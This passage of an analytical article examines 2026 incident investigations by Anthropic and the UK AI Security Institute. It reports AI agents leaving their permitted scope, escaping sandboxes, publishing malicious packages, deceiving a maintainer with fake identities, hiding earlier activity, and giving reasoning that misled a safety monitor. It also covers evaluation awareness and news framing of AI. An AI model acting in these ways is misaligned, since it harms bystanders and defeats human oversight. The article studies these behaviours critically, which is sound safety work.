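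Anthropic attributes the gap to bias, but some of it probably comes from the difference in context. The original model had spent hours in an exercise whose prompt ruled out internet access, and the fresh copies hadn't. A good replica of a real server produces the same output as the server itself, so the original model had reason to interpret that output differently. To isolate the bias, Anthropic would need to compare the original run with copies that had the prompt but not the model's earlier decisions.

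The model's answers to follow-up questions are harder to explain away. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to around 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when the package went out at about action 1,400. The prompt stayed the same throughout, while the evidence that the internet was real grew.

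The scaffold may have contributed to this drift. It compacted the conversation twice during the run, replacing the full history with a shorter version. Acknowledgements of possible harm fell to almost nothing after one compaction and jumped to about 40% after the other, so the model's statements about its situation depended partly on how the scaffold had summarised the conversation.

### Different faults in the other models

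The July explanation did not fit Opus 4.7, which answered 89% of the time, when asked during the attack, that the company was real. But it also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised, reasoning that the site was reachable from the exercise and shared the target's name. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the share of runs in which the model touched the real site fell only from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut that share to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read the site. A firmer note in the user's turn cut the share to zero.

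Opus 4.7 was reckless about permission. In re-runs, its reasoning included questions about who owned the site or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time. But it kept to limits when they were clear, so the missing limits in Anthropic's prompt are more to blame here than in the Mythos 5 case.

The research model ran tests to find out where it was and reasoned about them at length, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It interpreted 31% of the evidence as a sign that its environment was real, compared with 66% for fresh copies of the model. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias every time Anthropic asked.

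The most hopeful fact in the July report was this model's decision to stop. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and would have needed about 410 to reach 90%. If the disposition that kept it going in one stretch persisted through the rest, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, one good outcome in one run was very weak evidence that newer models behave better.

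Giving the model a way to stop would have made more difference. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for ending the task and tried to use it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. It still broke into a stranger's machine and never questioned whether it was allowed to, but of the four incidents, this is the one where the case for blaming the harness is strongest. Anthropic has examined it in less depth than the others.

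### What a model's own account is worth

Mythos 5's reasoning misled software as well as people. Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor it uses to review agents' work after the fact. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read the chain of thought, but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed.

Answers to later questions are no more reliable. In one exchange, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and what the model should do if it couldn't point to a grant. The model conceded that it had none, as it did in every sample, but the wording of the question strongly suggested that answer. Mythos 5 instead became more certain when challenged. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why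 it was carrying on regardless, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

The "confession" in the PocketOS case answered a question that was asked only once, so nobody can tell how much the wording affected it. Repeated questions are more useful because investigators can see what the answers depend on. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note, so its account changed with the stated audience, whichever answer is more accurate.

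Anthropic also checked whether the models' words matched their internal activity, using a tool that translates that activity into ordinary sentences. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, 44 (19%) had a translation indicating that the environment was real. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the translations repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But the translations can contain made-up content, and a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may merely describe the text the model was writing. Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own, and they add little to the case.

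Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a good reason to trust the researchers' interpretation, but not the model's account itself. Resampling deserves more weight in establishing a cause, because it measures what the model does when something changes. Chains of thought are still valuable for deciding what to change. Opus 4.7's reasoning showed that it assumed the target was in scope, and evidence about permission stopped it. Mythos 5's reasoning relied on being in a simulation, but evidence about the simulation mostly didn't stop it.

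### Trying other models

Anthropic also kept the transcript fixed and substituted other models, a test OpenAI had not reported for its own incident. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of samples, most other models in more than half, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in all of them. The test covered only the next turn, so its rates aren't comparable with those from the edited runs. The newer models weren't better on every transcript, since Opus 5 almost never held back on the research model's.

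To compare the models more fully, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5, and 22% and 21% for the older Opus 4.7 and 4.6. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier, and the results don't support the suggestion in July that more advanced models respond better.

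The absolute rates mean little, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users create such conditions. A more serious problem is that the test can't distinguish a model that does harm only in simulations from one that wrongly convinces itself that real settings are simulated. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, which is difficult to fix without testing models where they could harm real victims.

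Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but it regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions. One was trained on impossible exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these exercises and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it despite slightly worse alignment results. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

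That makes the release decision a plausible contributing cause, but biased reasoning alone can't explain the harm. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored somewhat worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet did far less harm in the simulated exercises. Persistence or skill may explain the difference.

Anthropic also ran its models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's incident. None of its production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce this kind of attack, a link OpenAI suspected but didn't test.

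### A necessary cause that was not enough

Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated, and it is surely right. But the misconfiguration wasn't a sufficient cause, because in the substitution test Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back at Mythos 5's decision point with the same connection open.

Suppose a demolition firm sends a worker to the wrong address and tells him the house is empty. The damage wouldn't happen without the firm's mistake, but the worker is also at fault if he finds dinner on the stove, decides it must be a prop and starts the bulldozer. His false belief excuses him only if it was reasonable to keep holding it. Anthropic's two accounts differ mainly on whether the models' belief was reasonable in this sense. In July, Anthropic thought it arguably was. By September, it thought the models, especially Mythos 5,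 had ignored too much evidence.

News reports of the September findings still gave different causes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", while SecurityWeek led with Mythos 5's recklessness. The Next Web was right about how the models reached the internet, but its explanation doesn't cover what they did once there.

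For Anthropic's own tests, the obvious first fix is to isolate the network, because that works whatever the model does. It won't help customers, whose agents often need the internet. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. But in Anthropic's own simulations of programming and data tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

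### METR's investigation

Anthropic designed these experiments, ran them on its own models and graded them largely with its own models. The September account is more credible than the July one because it has better evidence and is more damaging to Anthropic's product. Anthropic also has another interest, because it cites the incidents to support its call to pace frontier AI development. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders can't resample an internal research model without Anthropic's help.

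METR is supposed to provide the independent check. By 9 September it had signed an eight-week agreement with Anthropic, which the two can extend. The agreement allows METR to examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI set for its investigators. The Decoder reported that METR wants such investigations to establish what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

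As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no findings on the four incidents, although eight weeks from 9 September ended on 4 November. The list is incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that METR hadn't published any.

METR's other work at Anthropic doesn't fill the gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its reports.

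Anthropic can still redact material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say that Anthropic had done so. If Anthropic redacts an incident report as heavily, readers will learn whether METR agrees with the September account but will have little way to check METR's reasons.

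## The UK AI Security Institute's test incident

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a July 2026 test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) rather than Anthropic. The institute, a government body that assesses what the most advanced AI models can do, was measuring how well seven models could hack. It was the operator because it set the tasks, ran the machines and decided what the agents could reach. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain the incident.

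### Ten runs out of 122

The agents had to retrieve a flag from a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute ran the exercise 122 times across two ranges. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters to find the limit of what the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network and stopped every run within an hour.

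Staff then reviewed more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Most came from one agent running on Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that this agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change. When an outsider spotted the malicious code, the agent called it an honest mistake and tried to add it again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

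In September, Anthropic had stressed that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in the company's own four incidents. In the institute's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
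| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

All seven models had open internet access and no cyber filters, so comparing them works roughly like a substitution test for the model. If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, whichever model it used, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten bad runs only about once in 3,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs out of 43.

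But that calculation treats the runs as independent, and they weren't. One agent left behind accounts and other material with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. If only four of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have gone wrong without this help, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would be four runs against one. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, Mythos 5 would still account for at least four of those five runs about a quarter of the time. To find out how many runs would have gone wrong unaided, an investigator would have to put them in order and check what each agent had found before it misbehaved.

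The absence of incidents among the other five models is also only limited reassurance, because they had 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time.

Some of the prompts were also faulty. They prohibited the agent from using a network it needed for the intended solution, so it had reason to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 received such a prompt in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of them. This count is separate from the 10 runs in which agents acted against outsiders. If Mythos 5 got faulty prompts more often than the other models, the prompts explain part of its higher rate.

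### The institute's own explanation

The institute listed four contributing factors:

- The agent was persistent, and kept looking for a way through when its first attempts failed.
- The task was hard, and the faulty prompts sometimes made it look impossible.
- Internet access was open, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

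Three of the four factors concern the institute's own choices, which is unusually frank for an operator. It admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. Only persistence concerns the model's behaviour, and the institute contributed to that too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's later study of the incident, includes a system prompt that tells the agent not to give up if its first approach fails and to try different methods. An agent that keeps trying is following that instruction, though nothing in the prompt asked it to invent people.

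The institute also observed that misconfiguration could not explain every case, because in some runs the agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Faulty prompts may still have contributed, and comparing the rate of attacks under sound and faulty prompts would show how much they mattered.

The institute and OpenAI differed even on what the instructions were. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the institute's statement that it hadn't instructed the models to avoid the internet. But according to CTech, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions had used the internet in ways the test instructions explicitly prohibited. Both could be right if the instructions banned particular uses or networks but not the internet as a whole. OpenAI's account is harsher on its own model,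 since it means the model broke an explicit rule.

Anthropic at first emphasized testing, telling Axios that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, concluded instead that Anthropic had a weaker grasp of its models than it thought. By October, Anthropic had moved much closer to Yoon's view. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

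The institute changed its procedures before it had finished studying the model. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it has been adding live monitoring and checking about 40,000 past test samples for similar behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It treats the model's alignment as another contributing cause, to be investigated alongside the institute's own security failures.

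### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

In August the institute couldn't tell to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the institute had made them up. To test whether that belief drove the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues used a form of resampling, as Anthropic had for its own incidents.

They edited the summary that the scaffold writes when it compacts a long run.

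1. The researchers compacted the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code.
2. They edited the summary to add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the agent was on the live internet, that the accounts belonged to real people and that these people were not authorised targets.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access imitated the replies of outside systems, so nobody was at risk.
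4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

They ran each model 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16, for 225 runs per model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

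The direct order worked far better than the facts behind it, cutting attacks from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25. That suggests the institute's missing instructions were a contributing cause. But one of the 16 clarifications had already stated that the maintainers fell outside the authorised targets, so Mythos 5 could have worked out that it should stop. The results are therefore also a serious criticism of the model, because an agent shouldn't need an order not to attack a stranger, and 12% is a high failure rate once it has one. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers acknowledge that an order in the system prompt might work better than one in a summary.

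These figures measure how readily Mythos 5 continues an attack, which may be very different from how readily it starts one. When the experiment began, the agent had already contacted the maintainer, and the edited summary still listed further attack steps beside the warnings against the attack. An agent that treats the summary as its own notes has to choose between the steps and the warnings. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. XenoSpectrum's account of the October findings similarly says that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

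The experiment shows that one possible fault in the scaffold, a misleading summary produced by compaction, was not necessary for the attack to continue. The original summary had described real people as personas and parts of the real internet as simulated, which made the model's guess look like an established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones in all their runs, and Mythos 5 still attacked.

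### What the models answered and what they did

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. These were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was *real*, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A question about harm also prompts a model to consider harm, which it may not do while it is working, so the gap doesn't establish that these models knew they were harming someone and did it anyway. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the models seem not to have considered whether they were causing harm, which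 is a different fault from recognizing the harm and continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave are better evidence of bias. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, about 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was fictional, although many human programmers keep such files. About 12% cited the year, 2026, which is when Anthropic released the model. Some of the reasoning was circular. Mythos 5 argued that no responsible designer would expect it to attack a stranger, so the person it was attacking couldn't be a stranger.

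Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes would sometimes have supported the view that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably to complete the task. But they built their list of 15 invalid reasons from answers they had already seen, and 14 of the 15 occur in Mythos 5's answers, so the list may cover its errors better than those of other models.

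Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers had Opus 5 judge whether anything Mythos 5 saw during the attack justified the change. Opus 5 judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and in favour of a link in one. Anthropic had found a similar drift in its own incident, where Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less and less as it got closer to publishing its package. Similar drift in two incidents with different operators and targets is good evidence that it comes from the model.

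The October study also weakened a piece of evidence from August. Mythos 5's full reasoning is normally hidden, and a smaller model writes summaries of it. During the incident, the smaller model at one point refused to continue because the plans involved deception. According to The Record, the institute took the refusal as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. But when Järviniemi and colleagues re-ran the incident with summarised reasoning, they found such refusals in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning in a particular run was deceptive.

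### A hundred new scenarios

To see how often models start such attacks, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each had a permitted target and opened with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far each model went towards attacking an outsider, from investigating a possible victim to trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
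|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

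The simulations address the main weaknesses of the July comparison. They included far more runs, every model faced the same scenarios, and no run could leave anything behind for the next. In July, Mythos 5 misbehaved about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the simulations it tried to deliver malicious code about nine times as often. These measures aren't identical, but they agree well enough to conclude that the model was a major contributing cause of what happened in July.

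Some of the low scores may understate how far a model would go. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its stated reason was usually that something stood in the way, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more. By contrast, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 usually held back because they judged the attack to be out of scope or harmful.

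Newer models weren't always safer, either. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers think growing ability may explain part of the rise, because a more capable model faces fewer practical barriers. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, but its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

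### Better training or awareness of the test

Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, the same day as the institute. The two shared and discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models attacked far less. Anthropic also judged the incident about as serious as the one involving Mythos 5's malicious package in its own tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first.

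XenoSpectrum presents Anthropic and the institute as disagreeing about why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute replies that it can't confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to notice that they were in an alignment test. Both statements can be true, since the institute is saying only that its results can't separate the two explanations. Which explanation is right affects how far a customer should trust the improvement, because a model that holds back only when it suspects a test could score 0% in a simulation and still attack a real maintainer.

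The institute has some direct evidence for its doubt. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the newer Claude models. The researchers read the transcripts of the replicated incident and found that awareness of a possible test generally led models not to attack.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also behaved much worse in the replicated incident than in the new scenarios, where they almost never tried to deliver malicious code. One possible reason is that a summary taken from a real run gave them less reason to suspect a test. Another is that the replication put them in the middle of an attack, and models may be more likely to continue an attack than to start one.

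Anthropic's best evidence is its September finding that extra alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning. That experiment changed the model's training under controlled conditions, which the institute could not do. But it measured how the model reasoned, not whether it attacked, and Anthropic claimed only that the exercises "may account for some of the improvement". Anthropic also found that biased reasoning did not increase during its reinforcement learning runs, which makes it harder to say what went wrong with Mythos 5.

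A simple calculation supports Anthropic's position. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 attacked in only one of 300. If test awareness alone explained the difference, Mythos 5.1 would still attack in 60% of the runs where it did not suspect a test. It would then have had to suspect a test in all but about two of the 300 runs.

Other tests have found far less awareness than that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's general audits, internal signs of test awareness affected a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. If 35% applied to the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5.1 would have been unaware in 195 of its 300 runs and should have attacked in about 117 of them. The institute's scenarios may well have been easier to recognise as tests, and a model can suspect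 a test without writing it down. But awareness would have to be almost universal to explain the whole improvement, so a real change in the model probably explains part of it.

Researchers would get better evidence by directly changing whether the models suspect a test. As cheema argues, Anthropic reports how often its models recognise a test but gives little or no estimate of how this affects their behaviour. Researchers could tell Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test and see whether its 60% rate falls to the level of the newer models. They could also make the scenarios more realistic, as the institute is already trying to do, or suppress the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, and see whether the newer models begin to attack.

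The effect of training is harder to isolate, because training may also teach models to recognise tests. Only Anthropic could do it, by training two versions of one model, with and without the extra alignment exercises, and comparing how often each attacks when neither suspects a test. The institute is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review, but transcripts of Mythos 5 can't show why later models behave better.

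## How news reports describe AI systems as actors

Most people learn about an AI incident from a headline, which usually has room for one subject and one verb. The writer has to pick an actor, often before anyone has investigated the cause.

### One deletion in four headlines

All four of these invented headlines describe the PocketOS deletion accurately.

| Subject | Headline | What a reader can't learn from it |
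|---|---|---|
| The AI | AI agent deletes software firm's live database | PocketOS had left a powerful token within reach, and Railway's system deleted the backups too |
| A company | Railway wipes customer's database and backups after one request | An AI agent sent the request, and nobody had told it to |
| The user | Software firm leaves key to its database where AI agent can find it | The agent went looking for a credential and didn't check what it was deleting |
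| None (passive) | Software firm's database deleted in nine seconds | Who or what deleted it |

Naming a company can also suggest that it acted on purpose. *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, an October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, refers to "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face". The phrase identifies the responsible organisation, but a reader with no other information would think OpenAI's staff had ordered a break-in.

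Real headlines about that incident used several of these forms, sometimes in the same publication. Engadget's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) describes the models as the attackers and OpenAI only as admitting what they did. "On their own" is accurate in that nobody ordered the attack, but OpenAI had chosen the test and removed the usual safeguards. Five weeks later, the same site published *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026). That headline presents OpenAI as explaining the failures but doesn't specify whose they were. Time's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) refers to "rogue OpenAI models" and links to an earlier Time article about how OpenAI "lost control" of one.

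*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) separates two features of such wording: whether people strongly associate the verb with human activity, and whether the AI is the agent of the action. An editor can change the first by cutting "panicked" from "The agent panicked and deleted the database", which makes the AI sound less human. An editor can change the second by presenting the AI as a tool, as in the paper's example, "the model is used to perform a task". In an incident report, that wording would create a new problem, because it leaves out who was using the model.

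### AnthroScore and human coding

*Anthropomorphic framing* means describing a system with words for human thought, feeling or intention. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures it automatically, relying on English writers' habit of calling a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it".

1. Software finds each sentence that mentions the AI system and blanks out the mention.
2. A masked language model, which is a network trained to fill in missing words, assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank.
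3. The software adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns and, separately, those of the non-human pronouns.
4. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sums:

A = ln(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

A score of 0 means that the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The score for a whole text is the average over its sentences. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

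| Sentence | Human pronouns | Non-human pronouns | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "___ deleted the files and then apologised." | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 1.39 |
| "The firm restored ___ from a backup." | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.005 | −5.30 |

Half of the text describes the system as a person, but the average score is −1.96, which makes the text as a whole appear to treat the system as a thing. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) avoids this problem by counting the texts with at least one sentence that scores above zero. By that count, the share of research abstracts with anthropomorphic wording rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024.

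To check the score, two members of Cheng's team labelled 400 sentences by hand without seeing the results. After two rounds they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores.

But AnthroScore depends on the words around the blank, not on what the sentence asserts. Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples include a statement that large language models "don't actually think". A sentence in an incident report such as "___ broke into a company's servers and copied its files" would probably also score high, because until recently only people did that. Yet a reporter who wrote it about OpenAI's agents would be describing events literally.

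In *human coding*, people read each passage and classify it by written definitions. They can recognise a denial, a joke or a quotation, and can judge the name a writer gives the system, which AnthroScore blanks out. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, for example, classes even the phrase "artificially intelligent chatbot generator", from a Washington Post story about Google's LaMDA chatbot, as explicitly anthropomorphic. Many readers would find that too strict. Human coding is slow, and its results depend on what the coders count as anthropomorphic.

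### What researchers have counted

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) analyses 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Software picked out 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models and found the sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject. Human coders checked whether those sentences presented the model as an agent and whether they attributed a mind to it. The coders agreed reasonably well, with alphas of 0.76 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

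Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 742 of 1,631 articles (45%) presented the technology as an agent, but only 144 (9%) used words for thinking or understanding. None described it as having feelings. The use of mental words differed between outlets but not significantly between regions. Some of it was hostile, as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters". They conclude that such framing is present but not dominant.

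That is reassuring about words like "thinks", but the 45% matters more for blame, because a headline like "AI agent deletes database" presents the AI as the culprit without using any mental words. Journalists also seldom questioned this grammar. Only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as subject used a negation to deny it agency.

*When Algorithms 'Think'* (Verwilghen, 2025), a thesis at Utrecht University, distinguishes five types of anthropomorphic language. Incident coverage offers likely examples of each: "machine learning" (established), "escaped" (behavioural), "decided" (cognitive), PC Gamer's "cheerfully" (emotional) and "apologised" (social). Verwilghen also compared two methods of detecting this language. Parsing the grammar of 50,900 sentences found cases where the AI was described as actively doing something, while AnthroScore, applied to 1,000 sentences, found subtler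 and more metaphorical cases. A study that uses only one of these methods will therefore miss some anthropomorphic language.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) measured a broader impression, which it calls "AI anxiety", that AI is autonomous, opaque and independent of people. The study covered 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, published from six months before the launch of ChatGPT to six months after. Its index combined nine features, including whether AI was the agent in a headline, whether it took verbs normally used for people, and how many words expressed uncertainty about the future. The index rose by 11% after the launch, with a 61% rise in regional papers and a 7% fall in national ones.

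These figures are weak evidence that headlines gave AI more agency, because the index combines several features that could change independently. The features were also not very consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.587 when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Only 273 of the headlines came from before the launch, so the regional increase probably depends on a small number of early headlines.

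Other studies have even less to do with incident reporting. Cheng and colleagues found that news headlines scored higher than research abstracts, but all 13,719 headlines were for articles that cited research papers. In *The AI doctor will see you now*, Bunz and Braghieri (2022) studied 365 articles about medical AI from 1980 to 2019 and found that they tended to present the systems as outperforming human experts.

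None of these studies separates incident reports from other AI news, and those that give dates for their news coverage stop in 2024 or earlier, before the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into Hugging Face and deleted PocketOS's database. Newer work doesn't fill the gap. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* is about how readers react to edited descriptions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is an overview of risks. The cases below come mostly from critics who objected to them, so they show the effects this language can have but not how common it is.

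### "Admitted" and "apologised"

In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal sent subscribers a notification saying that ChatGPT, in a "stunning moment of self reflection", had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions". The man, Jacob Irwin, had become convinced during conversations with ChatGPT that he had found a way to travel faster than light. He was hospitalized several times for manic episodes. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, points out that ChatGPT produced the admission after Irwin's mother typed "please self-report what went wrong".

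That request implied that something had gone wrong, so a reply describing a fault was to be expected. The reply may still have been accurate, but the evidence for it was in Irwin's conversations, which a reporter could read directly. The chatbot's summary added no evidence about why it had encouraged him.

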